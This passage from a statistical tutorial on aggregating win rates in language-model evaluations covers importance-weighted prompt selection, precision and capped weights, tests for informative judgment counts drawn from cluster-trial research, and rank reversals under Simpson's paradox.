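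1. Use the verdicts so far to choose a sampling distribution $q(x)$, which must give every prompt in the target some chance of selection.
2. Draw a prompt from $q$ and collect one judgment on it.
3. Give that judgment the weight $p(x)/q(x)$.
4. Update the evidence for each model, and stop when one has enough.

The weight works because prompt $x$ comes up with probability $q(x)$ and then counts $p(x)/q(x)$ times. Its expected contribution is $q(x)\times p(x)/q(x)=p(x)$, whatever the sampling distribution. For the paper's two-prompt example, with the first prompt drawn three times as often as the second, the correction works out as follows:

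| Prompt | True win rate | Target share | Sampling share | Weight | Sampling share × weight × win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.75 |

The weights bring the result back to the intended 75%. The same reasoning applies in every round, so $q$ can change between rounds. It also holds when ties count as half a win.

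The evidence for each model is a running score that starts at 1. Each decisive judgment multiplies the winner's score by $2\nu$ and the loser's by $2(1-\nu)$, where $\nu$ is a number from one half up to 1 that reflects how one-sided the contest looks so far. It also multiplies both scores by the importance weight. With $\nu=0.75$, a win on the rarely drawn prompt multiplies the winner's score by 1.5 × 2, or 3. A win on the frequently drawn prompt multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.67, or 1, so it adds no evidence.

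For a 5% error rate, the comparison ends when either score reaches 20. The weaker model's score does not grow on average, so by a theorem called Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. To choose prompts, the procedure asks a language model which ones are likely to separate the two models. Poor predictions make the comparison slower but don't raise the 5% limit.

The paper's formula gives a less extreme split than three to one. For these two prompts, once the winner is clear, it gives the first about 58% of the draws. According to the paper's theory, that split takes about 9% fewer judgments than equal sampling when the permitted error rate is very small.

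The reported savings are larger. Much of the overall cut, to between 7% and 22% of the full budget, comes from comparing fewer pairs of models and stopping early. To isolate the effect of prompt selection, the team ran the same ranking algorithm, an adaptive form of quicksort, with prompts drawn at random:

| Data set | Judgments used, random prompts | Judgments used, selected prompts | Reduction |
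|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 13.4% | 9.7% | 28% |
| PPE | 27.1% | 21.8% | 20% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.9% | 6.8% | 43% |

Other versions of the algorithm gained less from prompt selection, and some needed more judgments with it. One version of quicksort used 15.9% of LMArena's judgments with selected prompts and 13.6% with random ones. In comparisons of single pairs of models, prompt selection needed fewer judgments than random sampling for only 57% to 59% of pairs. Selecting prompts is cheap, though, at 2 to 10 cents in model fees for each human judgment saved.

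The procedure is designed to find the better model, and sampling for that purpose can make the win rate less precise. With three-to-one sampling in the two-prompt example, the variance of the weighted win rate is 60% higher than with equal sampling. Weights can also be very large in the paper's experiments, where a language model shortlists ten prompts in each round and all the others together have a 0.1% chance of selection. If the prompts have equal target shares, one from outside the shortlist can have a weight of nearly 1,000.

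An evaluator who plans to publish the win rate should therefore limit the weights. For example, drawing prompts from the target distribution at least half the time keeps every weight at 2 or below. Hait also advises controlling the largest weight when designing the sampling plan, because a plan with low variance can still give wide confidence intervals if some weights are extreme. When a single target distribution is fixed in advance, his default is to sample from it, which makes every weight 1.

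### Weighting for precision

The weights described so far determine which population the win rate describes. Precision weights aim for the smallest possible standard error. They weight each prompt by the inverse of the variance of its win rate, which under the variance model in the previous section gives

$$w_i=\frac{m_i}{1+(m_i-1)\rho}$$

When ρ = 0, the weight is $m_i$ and the result is the pooled rate. When ρ = 1, extra judgments on a prompt add no information, so every weight is 1 and the result is the per-prompt average. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, the weight rises with the judgment count but never exceeds $1/\rho$.

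At ρ = 0.1, a prompt with 5 judgments has a weight of 3.57 and one with 50 has a weight of 8.47. The running example's win rate is then

$$\frac{6\times3.57\times0.80+2\times8.47\times0.40}{6\times3.57+2\times8.47}=0.62$$

The result depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Weight of a popular prompt ÷ weight of an ordinary one | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 7.0 | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.62 |
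| 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Analysts often use these weights without realising it, because mixed-effects models apply them automatically. Such a model treats each judgment as the sum of an overall mean, an effect shared by all judgments on the same prompt, and random noise. The software estimates ρ from the data, then estimates the overall mean by weighting each prompt by the formula above. Generalised estimating equations, another standard method for clustered data, use the same weights if the analyst assumes all pairs of judgments on a prompt are equally correlated. The formula applies to linear models, but logistic models have no equally simple version.

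If prompts' judgment counts are unrelated to their win rates, precision weighting gives a more precise estimate than either standard summary. With the running example's counts and ρ = 0.06, the per-prompt average and the pooled rate are each as precise as about 39 independent judgments, while the precision-weighted average is as precise as 50. At ρ = 0.14, its advantage over the per-prompt average is smaller, with 32 independent judgments compared with 29.

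In *Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes*, Guittet, Ravaud and Giraudeau (2006) simulated trials in which 20% of the clusters contained 80% of the participants, and analysed them with mixed models. The estimates had no meaningful bias, because cluster size was unrelated to outcome in the simulations. However, uneven sizes made real effects harder to detect. With 10 clusters per arm and ρ = 0.02, the chance of detecting one fell from the planned 80% to 62%, and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 9%. Of the corrections they tested for planning such trials, the one based on precision weights worked best.

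### When counts are informative

Precision weights cause bias when judgment counts are associated with win rates. Kahan and colleagues showed this by simulating their invented trial, which had 30 small clusters (10 participants each, effect 5) and 30 large ones (100 participants each, effect 1). The true average effect across participants was 1.36. For each value of ρ, they generated 2,000 data sets and analysed them in three ways. Mixed-effects models and estimating equations that assumed equal correlation within clusters gave biased estimates, but ordinary regression with cluster-robust standard errors did not, because it gives every participant equal weight.

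The simulation measured bias only against the participant average, but the weights imply that the cluster average has the same problem. If the fitted ρ is 0.1, a small cluster has a weight of 5.26 and a large one 9.17. The estimate then approaches

$$\frac{5.26\times5+9.17\times1}{5.26+9.17}=2.46$$

which is well above the participant average of 1.36 and well below the cluster average of 3. Adding clusters doesn't help, because the error comes from the weights.

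Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, argue that this weighted average is also a poor choice of estimand. It depends on ρ, so the data partly determine the question the trial answers. If an evaluator computing win rates fits a separate model to each method, the same prompts would get different weights for methods with different values of ρ, and part of the gap between the methods' scores could come from the weights.

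The same paper reanalyses a trial of a sedation protocol for 2,449 critically ill children in 31 clusters of 12 to 272 patients. One outcome was noisy breathing after doctors removed the breathing tube. The estimated odds ratio was 1.83 (p = 0.03) for one version of the participant average but 1.38 (p = 0.17) for one version of the cluster average. When the target was the participant average, methods with the correct weights gave statistically significant effects, while mixed models and estimating equations with equal correlation gave smaller effects that were not significant.

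Comparing two methods on the same prompts resembles a crossover trial, in which every cluster receives both treatments at different times. *What is estimated in cluster randomized crossover trials with informative sizes?* (2025) examines several models for such trials. One common mixed model allows extra correlation between participants in the same cluster and period. When sizes are informative, its estimates don't converge to any meaningful estimand, even if the data are reweighted by the inverse of the cluster or period sizes.

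Informative counts can also cancel the gain in precision. In the running example, the precision-weighted win rate at ρ = 0.1 has a clustered standard error of 0.086, compared with 0.065 for the per-prompt average and 0.062 for the pooled rate. The weights split the total almost evenly between two groups of prompts with very different win rates, so the result is especially sensitive to how many prompts from each group are in the sample.

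The argument for mixed models applies when cluster size is not informative. Blette, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials*, point out that mixed models are then unbiased and can be notably more efficient than the alternatives. Linear mixed models also remain reliable then, even if other parts of the model are wrong. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, warn that allowing for informative cluster size when it is absent wastes information.

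Their review also describes a result by Neuhaus and McCulloch. Under certain conditions, a linear mixed model can estimate a variable's effect correctly even when cluster size is informative, although its estimate of the overall level may be wrong. For win rates, the model could estimate the gap between two methods correctly if the gap is the same on every prompt and the balance of judgments between the methods doesn't depend on the judgment count. The result doesn't cover a single method's win rate, which is an overall level, or a gap that varies between prompts, as it usually will if the methods have different strengths.

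Hemming and Taljaard (2022), in *Estimands in cluster trials*, argue that analysts should choose weights to match the question before considering efficiency, even if this makes trials somewhat less efficient. They consider informative cluster sizes hard to rule out in most trials. Matching weights to the question is also safer for win rates, since the gain from precision weights is often small and the bias can be large. Precision weights are reasonable when the design makes annotation counts uninformative, for example if evaluators assign extra annotators to prompts at random.

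### Capping the counts

A cap limits the influence of heavily judged prompts more directly. With a cap of $c$, the weight is the judgment count or $c$, whichever is smaller:

$$w_i=\min(m_i,\,c)$$

With a cap of 10, ordinary prompts in the running example keep their weight of 5 and popular prompts get a weight of 10. The win rate is (6 × 5 × 0.80 + 2 × 10 × 0.40)/50, or 64%. Precision weights at ρ = 0.1 gave nearly the same win rate because they also level off at 10. Here, a cap of 5 or less gives the per-prompt average, and a cap of 50 or more gives the pooled rate.

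Capping a prompt's weight is better than discarding some of its judgments. Keeping a random ten of the fifty judgments on a popular prompt gives the same result on average, but makes that prompt's win rate much noisier. An evaluator can avoid the added noise by calculating the win rate from all fifty judgments and capping only the prompt's weight.

A capped win rate describes a typical judgment in a collection where no prompt counts more than $c$ times. A cap makes sense if repeats reflect real demand up to some point and something else beyond it, as with the greetings on Chatbot Arena. However, that point is rarely clear from the data. Raising the cap from 10 to 25 lowers A's win rate from 64% to 55%, so an evaluator who chooses the cap after seeing the results has considerable freedom to favour one method. Small differences in wording also weaken a cap. If forty users send the same greeting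 in four wordings, ten users for each, a cap of 10 has no effect unless the evaluator merges the wordings.

### The effective number of prompts

Unequal weights make a result depend on fewer prompts. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The effective number of prompts is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights, it equals the actual number of prompts. In the running example, the pooled rate gives six prompts a weight of 5 and two a weight of 50, so the effective number is 130²/(6 × 5² + 2 × 50²), or about 3.3. Pooling the eight prompts is therefore roughly like taking a plain average over three. The formula uses only the weights, so evaluators can apply it before they look at any verdicts.

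| Weighting in the running example | Weight of a popular prompt ÷ weight of an ordinary one | Win rate | Effective number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt average | 1 | 0.70 | 8.0 |
| Cap of 10 | 2 | 0.64 | 7.1 |
| Precision weights, ρ = 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Inverse-probability weights, 10% and 2% sampling | 5 | 0.55 | 4.6 |
| Post-stratification, 75% letters | 9 | 0.50 | 3.4 |
| Pooled rate | 10 | 0.49 | 3.3 |

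The formula assumes that all prompt win rates are equally variable and unrelated to the weights. Under pooling, the prompts with the largest weights also have the most judgments, so their win rates are less noisy and the formula overstates the loss. If ρ were 0, pooling would be the most precise choice, but the formula would still give an effective number of prompts of 3.3.

The formula can also understate the loss. In the two-prompt example with three-to-one sampling, applying it to single judgments gives 200 judgments an effective sample size of 150. The true figure is about 125, because verdicts on the rarely drawn prompt are less predictable and also have the larger weight.

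A low effective number is not always a reason to change the weights. If three-quarters of a service's requests are for letters, an evaluation with only two letter prompts contains little information about the service, and equal weights would hide this. Hait considers Kish's formula useful for checking data already collected. When researchers can still plan the sample, he recommends allocating it to suit the target, which here would mean collecting more letter prompts.

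## Testing whether judgment counts are related to who wins

An evaluator can use the judgments already collected to check whether judgment counts are related to who wins. The evaluator tabulates the counts, plots the prompt win rates against them, computes both summaries, and tests the difference between the summaries.

### Counts and plots

A useful table of judgment counts per prompt gives the smallest, median and largest count, the coefficient of variation, and the share of all judgments that fall on the most heavily judged prompts. If every prompt has the same count, the counts cannot be related to who wins, so no test is needed. In the running example, two of the eight prompts have 100 of the 130 judgments, or 77%, so those two largely determine the pooled rate.

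In the plot, each prompt is a point, with its judgment count on the horizontal axis and its win rate on the vertical axis. A logarithmic scale for the counts helps when some are ten times others. Prompts with few judgments scatter widely by chance, since three judgments without ties can only give a win rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The evaluator looks for a change in the average height of the points from left to right, which is easier to see after averaging the win rates within bands of similar counts. To compare two methods, the evaluator plots the difference between their win rates on each prompt instead.

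An ordinary least-squares line through the points is flat exactly when the pooled rate and the per-prompt average are equal, because the line's slope and the gap between the two rates are both proportional to the covariance of counts and win rates. Win rates can still vary with counts when the line is flat. For example, if A does well on rare prompts and on very common ones but badly in between, the pooled rate and the per-prompt average may be equal while a capped or precision-weighted win rate differs from both.

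### The standard error of the difference

Both summaries come from the same prompts, so the standard error of their difference has to come from each prompt's effect on both. Giving prompt $i$ slightly more weight moves the pooled rate in proportion to $m_i(p_i-\hat R)/\bar m$ and the per-prompt average in proportion to $p_i-\bar p$. The prompt's contribution to the difference is therefore

$$u_i=\frac{m_i(p_i-\hat R)}{\bar m}-(p_i-\bar p)$$

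These contributions add up to zero, and the standard error follows from their spread:

$$\text{SE}(\hat R-\bar p)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^2}$$

The evaluator divides the difference by this standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. If two methods have the same counts, the evaluator can test whether counts affect the gap between them by replacing $p_i$ with the difference in their win rates on each prompt.

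Suppose a benchmark has 160 general prompts with three judgments each and 40 translation prompts with five each, because the team had spare translators. Method A wins 60% of the time on general prompts and 45% of the time on translation prompts. Within each group, the standard deviation of the prompt win rates is 0.30.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt average | 57.0% | 2.2 points | 52.7% to 61.3% |
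| Pooled rate | 55.6% | 2.3 points | 51.2% to 60.0% |
| Difference | −1.4 points | 0.5 points | −2.4 to −0.4 points |

The difference is 2.7 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.007.

### Why overlapping intervals prove nothing

The first two intervals in the table overlap almost completely, but overlap is a poor test of whether two estimates agree, even when they are independent. If their standard errors are equal, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 is enough to be significant.

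The two summaries are also strongly correlated (0.97 in this example) because a sample that happens to contain easy prompts raises both. Most of their uncertainty therefore cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Treating them as independent would give the difference a standard error of 3.1 points, six times too large.

The same thing happens in real data. *Saturation in G* (Lee, Harhay and Li, 2026) re-analysed a trial of a pain programme whose clusters were 105 primary care providers with 2 to 12 patients each. The programme lowered pain scores by 0.63 points averaged over patients and by 0.70 averaged over providers. The standard errors of these two estimates were about 0.19 and 0.20, but the test statistic implies a standard error of only 0.07 for their difference. The difference was still not significant (p = 0.36).

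### When there are few prompts

The formula for $u_i$ is a linear approximation, and it fails badly on the running example. The difference there is −20.8 points, with a standard error of 0.35 points by the formula, 1.5 by the jackknife, and 6.0 by a bootstrap of whole prompts.

The formula measures how much the gap changes when the mix of prompts shifts slightly. With these two kinds of prompt, the gap is widest when about 24% of prompts are popular. The sample has 25%, so a slight shift barely changes the gap. A large shift can remove it, because a sample with no popular prompts has no gap.

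With so few prompts, an evaluator can shuffle the counts instead. There are 28 ways to assign the two counts of 50 to the eight prompts, and only the actual assignment produces a gap as large as 20.8 points, so the p-value is 1/28, or 0.036. This test is approximate because it treats all the win rates as equally noisy, although those based on five judgments are noisier than those based on fifty. Blette and colleagues mention shuffling cluster sizes as a possible test for trials but leave developing it to later work.

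### Formal tests from clinical trials

Formal tests for informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials are recent. In *Model-robust standardization in cluster-randomized trials*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that the participant-average and cluster-average treatment effects are equal. For a difference in means, this is equivalent to zero covariance between a cluster's size and its treatment effect. Their statistic is the estimated difference between the two averages divided by its jackknife standard error. They compare it with a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one.

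Blette and colleagues test the same hypothesis in three ways. Their model-assisted test multiplies each cluster's mean outcome by $N_i/\bar N-1$, where $N_i$ is the cluster's size and $\bar N$ the average size, then compares the products between treated and control clusters. For a single win rate, the average of the corresponding products, $p_i(m_i/\bar m-1)$, is exactly the pooled rate minus the per-prompt average. Their randomisation test reassigns the treatment labels among clusters, typically 5,000 times, and counts how often the recomputed statistic is at least as extreme as the observed one. Their model-based test fits a regression in which the treatment effect can change with cluster size and tests the coefficient for that change.

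The simulated trials had 30, 60 or 100 clusters, half with 20 to 50 participants and half with 50 to 80. The true difference between the two averages ranged from −0.6 to 0.6, and individual outcomes had a random spread of 1 within clusters. Each test was meant to give false positives 5% of the time.

| Test | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | About 5% if the model has the right shape; about 10% with 30 clusters if it does not | High with the right shape |
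| Model-assisted | About 5% | Often low, especially with 30 clusters |
| Model-assisted, adjusted for other cluster characteristics | Too many below about 70 clusters | Higher if the adjustment is correct |
| Randomisation, with or without adjustment | About 5% | Similar to the model-assisted test without adjustment; higher with a correct one |

An older test, which checks only whether outcomes vary with cluster size, performed poorly throughout, because outcomes can vary with cluster size without making the two averages of a treatment effect differ. For a single method's win rate, though, an association between judgment counts and outcomes is what makes the two summaries differ.

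The three newer tests can disagree on real data. Blette and colleagues applied them to the sedation trial in 31 children's intensive care units, this time looking at how long patients stayed on a ventilator. In the plot, the protocol appeared to shorten ventilation in small units and lengthen it in large ones. Without adjustment, all three p-values were between 0.67 and 0.70. After adjustment for unit size and patients' risk of death, they were 0.80 for the model-based test, 0.064 for the model-assisted test and 0.15 for the randomisation test. Blette and colleagues trust the randomisation test most with so few clusters, and they found no definitive evidence of informative size.

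Lee and colleagues simulated trials with 40 clusters, where the true effect was 3.1 averaged over participants and 2.375 averaged over clusters. They measured how often tests detected the difference between these two averages. A test comparing simple weighted estimates detected it in 48% of trials, and a version based on Li and colleagues' standardised estimates did so in about 25%. The figure rose to 98.5% when the researchers included cluster size and its interaction with treatment in the model, predicted every participant's outcome under both treatments, and averaged the predictions. With yes-or-no outcomes, the three figures were 62%, 38% and 73%.

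Tests on win rates should do better than the simpler methods did here, because an evaluator can observe both competing methods on every prompt. A cluster in these trials receives only one treatment, so its own treatment effect can't be observed, and chance differences between treated and control clusters add noise.

### The TRIGGER trial

Before these tests existed, Kahan, Li and colleagues looked for the problem in TRIGGER, a trial in six hospitals with 91 to 201 patients each (*Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, 2023). TRIGGER compared a liberal transfusion policy for patients with bleeding in the upper gut with a restrictive one, which gives transfusions only at a lower haemoglobin level. The researchers estimated the effect on 17 outcomes, first weighting patients equally and then weighting hospitals equally. The two estimates differed by more than 10% for five outcomes.

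| Outcome | Effect averaged over patients (95% interval) | Effect averaged over hospitals (95% interval) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated health (EQ-5D VAS), points | 4.15 (−3.37 to 11.66) | 2.84 (−7.37 to 13.04) | −32% |
| Quality of life (EQ-5D), score | 0.058 (−0.046 to 0.162) | 0.050 (−0.115 to 0.215) | −14% |
| Clots or blocked blood supply in hospital, odds ratio | 0.43 (0.07 to 2.48) | 0.33 (0.06 to 1.77) | −24% |
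| Clots or blocked blood supply by day 28, odds ratio | 0.49 (0.16 to 1.50) | 0.41 (0.14 to 1.21) | −17% |
| Further bleeding in hospital, odds ratio | 0.48 (0.12 to 2.01) | 0.43 (0.10 to 1.84) | −11% |

For the other 12 outcomes, including deaths, infections and days in hospital, the differences ranged from −9% to +8%. A mixed-effects model estimated the effect on self-rated health at 3.23, between the two averages.

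With only six hospitals, one unusual hospital can produce a gap. All ten intervals in the table are consistent with no effect, and a 32% change in an effect that might be zero means little. In a simulation without informative cluster size, a gap as extreme as the one for self-rated health appeared 19% of the time. Five or more gaps above 10% appeared only 4.8% of the time, which is the study's best evidence that chance alone did not produce the gaps.

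Kahan and colleagues also point out that all five differences are negative, whereas chance would produce both signs. This is weaker support than it looks, because weighting hospitals equally made the restrictive policy look less beneficial on the two questionnaire outcomes but more beneficial on the other three, where an odds ratio further below 1 means a larger benefit. The outcomes also overlap, since a clot in hospital will usually count by day 28 as well. For the two questionnaire outcomes, 46% of patients had no data, so the researchers could not rule out that missing answers caused those two differences.

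TRIGGER shows that the choice of average can visibly change a trial's estimates, but it can't show that hospital size caused the change or how common the problem is.

### What a non-significant result allows

If very uneven judgment counts really are unrelated to win rates, even an evaluator who wants the win rate on a typical judgment will usually get a better estimate from the per-prompt average. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to test for a relationship first and, if the result is not significant, report whichever summary has the smaller standard error.

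But a non-significant test often means only that the evaluation was too small. If the figures in the translation example were the true values, the test would detect the gap about 78% of the time with 200 prompts and 26% with 50. The test is therefore most likely to miss an association in small evaluations, where extra precision is most attractive.

Blette and colleagues simulated this two-step procedure in trials with 100 clusters, where the true average effect on participants was zero. They compared it with always using a method that is unbiased for that average. The two-step procedure tested for informative cluster size and, when the test was not significant, used estimating equations that assume equal correlation within clusters. Its results were sound when cluster size was uninformative, or so informative that the test almost always detected it. At levels in between, its results were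 biased and included too many false positives, so Blette and colleagues advise against choosing an estimator this way.

Some trialists would accept a small bias in exchange for a smaller sample. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge this reasoning but reply that the gain in precision and the bias both depend on the intraclass correlation, so the gain may be largest where the bias is worst. The bias can also shrink the estimated effect, which cancels the gain in power. For win rates, the case for switching aggregation levels is weakest when judgment counts vary little. In the translation example, moving from the pooled rate to the per-prompt average reduces the standard error by less than a tenth of a point and changes the estimate by 1.4 points.

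It is better to choose the summary based on the estimand and run the test afterwards. Kahan and colleagues' framework for trials likewise starts with the estimand, then covers the assumptions behind the analysis, then checks of those assumptions and sensitivity analyses. When planning an evaluation, it is reasonable to test first on separate data, such as data from a pilot study.

An interval for the difference is more useful than a p-value. If an evaluator decides beforehand that gaps under three points don't matter, the translation example's interval of −2.4 to −0.4 shows a real difference that is too small to matter. With an interval of −6 to +5, the difference would not be significant, but it could still be large enough to change the conclusion.

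### When the test rejects

If the result is significant, readers need to know which summary they are looking at, although the test doesn't show which one is right. The next step is to find the prompts responsible for the result.

The evaluator should first look for a few very common prompts. Leaving out one prompt at a time can miss them. In the running example, removing one popular prompt only narrows the gap from 20.8 points to 19.3, while removing both eliminates it. A better test is to remove the most heavily judged prompts cumulatively and track how the gap changes. The evaluator should then read those prompts, because fifty greetings should be weighted differently from fifty requests for the same legal letter.

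If no small group explains the gap, the evaluator can compute it within each category. In the translation example, the counts within each category are equal, so both gaps are zero and the overall gap comes entirely from the extra translators. Weighting the two categories by a stated mix of uses then keeps staffing from affecting the result.

A stopping rule can also create a gap. To check for this, the evaluator can recompute the per-prompt average using only the judgments that every prompt was guaranteed to receive. A clear change from the original average suggests that the stopping rule contributed to the gap.

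Missing verdicts can do the same if calls to a model judge fail more often on the prompts where A is weak, and they may have done so in TRIGGER. Tabulating failed calls by prompt and by answer length will usually reveal this.

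## When the aggregation level changes which method ranks first

The gap between the per-prompt average win rate and the pooled win rate can differ between methods. As a result, two methods can swap ranks when only the aggregation rule changes. This is called a rank reversal.

### The reversal condition

Suppose judges compare methods A and B with the same reference model, on the same prompts, with the same judgment count $m_i$ for both methods on each prompt. Let $d_i=p_{A,i}-p_{B,i}$ be A's lead on prompt $i$. The mean of these leads, $\bar d$, is A's lead in per-prompt averages. Applying the covariance identity to each method and subtracting gives A's lead in pooled rates:

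$$\text{pooled lead}=\bar d+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m_i,d_i)}{\bar m}$$

The order reverses when the covariance term has the opposite sign to $\bar d$ and is larger in magnitude. A's lead over B has to shrink on heavily judged prompts by enough to make its overall lead negative, so it isn't enough for both methods to do worse on those prompts.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a general version of this rule for classifiers, whose scores researchers either pool over all classes or average class by class. This version applies to scores calculated by dividing one sum of counts by another, so it covers win rates but not leaderboard ratings fitted with a statistical model.

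Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives a more practical form. If $r$ is the correlation between $m_i$ and $d_i$, and CV is the coefficient of variation of the counts, the order reverses when $r$ has the opposite sign to $\bar d$ and

$$|\bar d|<|r|\times\text{CV}\times\text{SD of }d_i$$

Since $|r|$ can't exceed 1, pooling can't reverse a per-prompt lead larger than CV times the standard deviation of the $d_i$. The table gives the largest lead that pooling could reverse if that standard deviation is 0.4, which is about what chance alone produces when two evenly matched methods each have three judgments per prompt.

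| Judgment counts | CV | $r=-0.1$ | $r=-0.3$ | $r=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three per prompt, but five on a fifth of prompts | 0.24 | 0.9 points | 2.8 points | 9.4 points |
| Moderately uneven | 0.50 | 2.0 points | 6.0 points | 20 points |
| As uneven as in the running example | 1.20 | 4.8 points | 14 points | 48 points |

A few extra annotators can therefore reverse only narrow leads, unless the correlation is very strong. When counts are as uneven as those in the running example, a correlation of only −0.15 can reverse a 7-point lead, which is the median improvement in the published comparisons that Anand collected.

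### Adding method B to the running example

Method B wins 3 of 5 judgments on each ordinary prompt and 25 of 50 on each popular one.

| Prompts | Judgments on each | A's win rate | B's win rate | A's lead ($d_i$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 7 and 8 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Per-prompt average | | 0.700 | 0.575 | +0.125 |
| Pooled rate | | 0.492 | 0.523 | −0.031 |

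The covariance of $m_i$ and $d_i$ is −2.53. Dividing it by the mean count of 16.25 gives −0.156, and adding that to the per-prompt lead of 0.125 gives the pooled lead of −0.031. In the second form of the condition, the correlation is −1, and the coefficient of variation (1.20) times the standard deviation of the $d_i$ (0.130) is 0.156, which is larger than the per-prompt lead of 0.125.

A wins one more judgment than B on each of the six ordinary prompts, for a surplus of six. B wins five more than A on each of the two popular prompts, for a surplus of ten. B therefore leads by four judgments overall, even though A wins more prompts.

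Other weightings fall between these two results. The order changes when a popular prompt counts exactly six times as much as an ordinary one:

| Weighting | Weight of a popular prompt ÷ weight of an ordinary one | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt average | 1 | 0.700 | 0.575 |
| Cap of 10 | 2 | 0.640 | 0.560 |
| Cap of 25 | 5 | 0.550 | 0.538 |
| Cap of 30 | 6 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Post-stratification, 75% letters | 9 | 0.500 | 0.525 |
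| Pooled rate | 10 | 0.492 | 0.523 |

This crossing point is worth reporting because readers can compare it with their own view of how much the popular prompts matter. A reader who thinks those prompts deserve three times the weight of the others should prefer A, whatever the exact figure.

When both methods have the same weights, a reversal requires each method to be better on some prompts, because if A led on every prompt, every weighted average of the $d_i$ would be positive. A reversal therefore suggests that choosing the method by type of prompt might beat using either one throughout. Sending ordinary prompts to A and popular ones to B would give a per-prompt average of 0.725 and a pooled rate of 0.569, both higher than either method achieves alone. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the same judgments used to choose the better method for each type of prompt.

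### Simpson's paradox

If the judgment counts differ between methods, pooling can put a method behind even though it is better on every prompt. Consider two methods on an easy prompt and a hard one:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 9/10 = 0.90 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Hard prompt | 30/100 = 0.30 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Per-prompt average | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pooled rate | 39/110 = 0.355 | 82/110 = 0.745 |

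A leads by 10 points on each prompt but trails by 39 points in the pooled rates. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It occurs here because 91% of A's judgments are on the hard prompt and 91% of B's are on the easy one, so the pooled rates mostly compare A's performance on the hard prompt with B's on the easy one.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, define the bias more broadly, as any difference between an aggregate score and the average of the same score over single cases. This difference also matters for training, because a model trained to raise the average can get worse on the aggregate score.

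An evaluator can measure how much of a pooled gap comes from the methods and how much from the counts. Let $w_{A,i}$ be the share of A's judgments that fall on prompt $i$, and define $w_{B,i}$ in the same way. Then

$$\hat R_A-\hat R_B=\sum_i\frac{w_{A,i}+w_{B,i}}{2}\,(p_{A,i}-p_{B,i})+\sum_i(w_{A,i}-w_{B,i})\,\frac{p_{A,i}+p_{B,i}}{2}$$

The first sum compares the methods using the same weights for both. The second measures the effect of judging them on different mixes of prompts. In this example, the first sum is +10 points and the second is −49. In the running example, the second sum is zero because A and B have the same counts.

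By this formula, it is harmless for one method to have more judgments in total, as long as each prompt makes up the same share of both methods' judgments. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that Chatbot Arena samples the best models more often to improve users' experience. This alone would not cause Simpson's paradox, but differences in the mix of prompts could, and these can arise when models are on the site at different times. For example, a model tested only in April 2023 would have received a much smaller share of Russian prompts than one tested only in December 2024. If both models do worse on Russian prompts, the earlier one has an unfair advantage in a plain pooled rate.

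### Methods that cover different prompts

Per-prompt averaging removes the paradox only if both methods have judgments on the same prompts. Suppose a benchmark has five easy prompts and five hard ones. A's win rate is 0.90 on each easy prompt and 0.30 on each hard one, while B's is 0.80 and 0.20. If the judge returns verdicts for A on every prompt but none for B on four of the hard prompts, A averages 0.60 over ten prompts and B averages 0.70 over six, so B ranks first even though A has the higher win rate on every prompt.

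| | Easy prompts with verdicts | Hard prompts with verdicts | Per-prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0.60 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0.70 |

B now leads by 10 points, although A is better on every prompt that both methods share. The per-prompt average weights the prompts it includes equally but gives missing prompts zero weight, so the prompt weights again differ between the methods.

Comparing A and B only on the six prompts they share restores the right order, with A at 0.80 and B at 0.70. It also changes the estimand, because five of those six prompts are easy. If the evaluator knows which prompts are hard, post-stratification gives the full-benchmark win rates of 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, provided that B's one remaining hard prompt resembles the four missing ones.

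The safest approach is to repeat failed judgments until both methods cover the whole benchmark. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should compare the methods only on prompts where both have judgments and report how many there are, as *JudgeSense* does when different judges fail on different items.

### Different estimands or noise

The observed ranking can reverse between aggregation levels because the two estimands rank the methods differently, or because one of the leads is so small that its sign is due to chance. More prompts would confirm the reversal in the first case but would often remove it in the second.

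To tell these apart, the evaluator needs a paired interval for each lead. The table gives 95% intervals for the running example and for an evaluation with ten times as many prompts in the same mix.

| A's lead | Estimate | Interval with 8 prompts | Interval with 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt average | +12.5 points | +0.9 to +24.1 | +9.6 to +15.4 |
| Pooled rate | −3.1 points | −14.1 to +7.9 | −5.8 to −0.3 |

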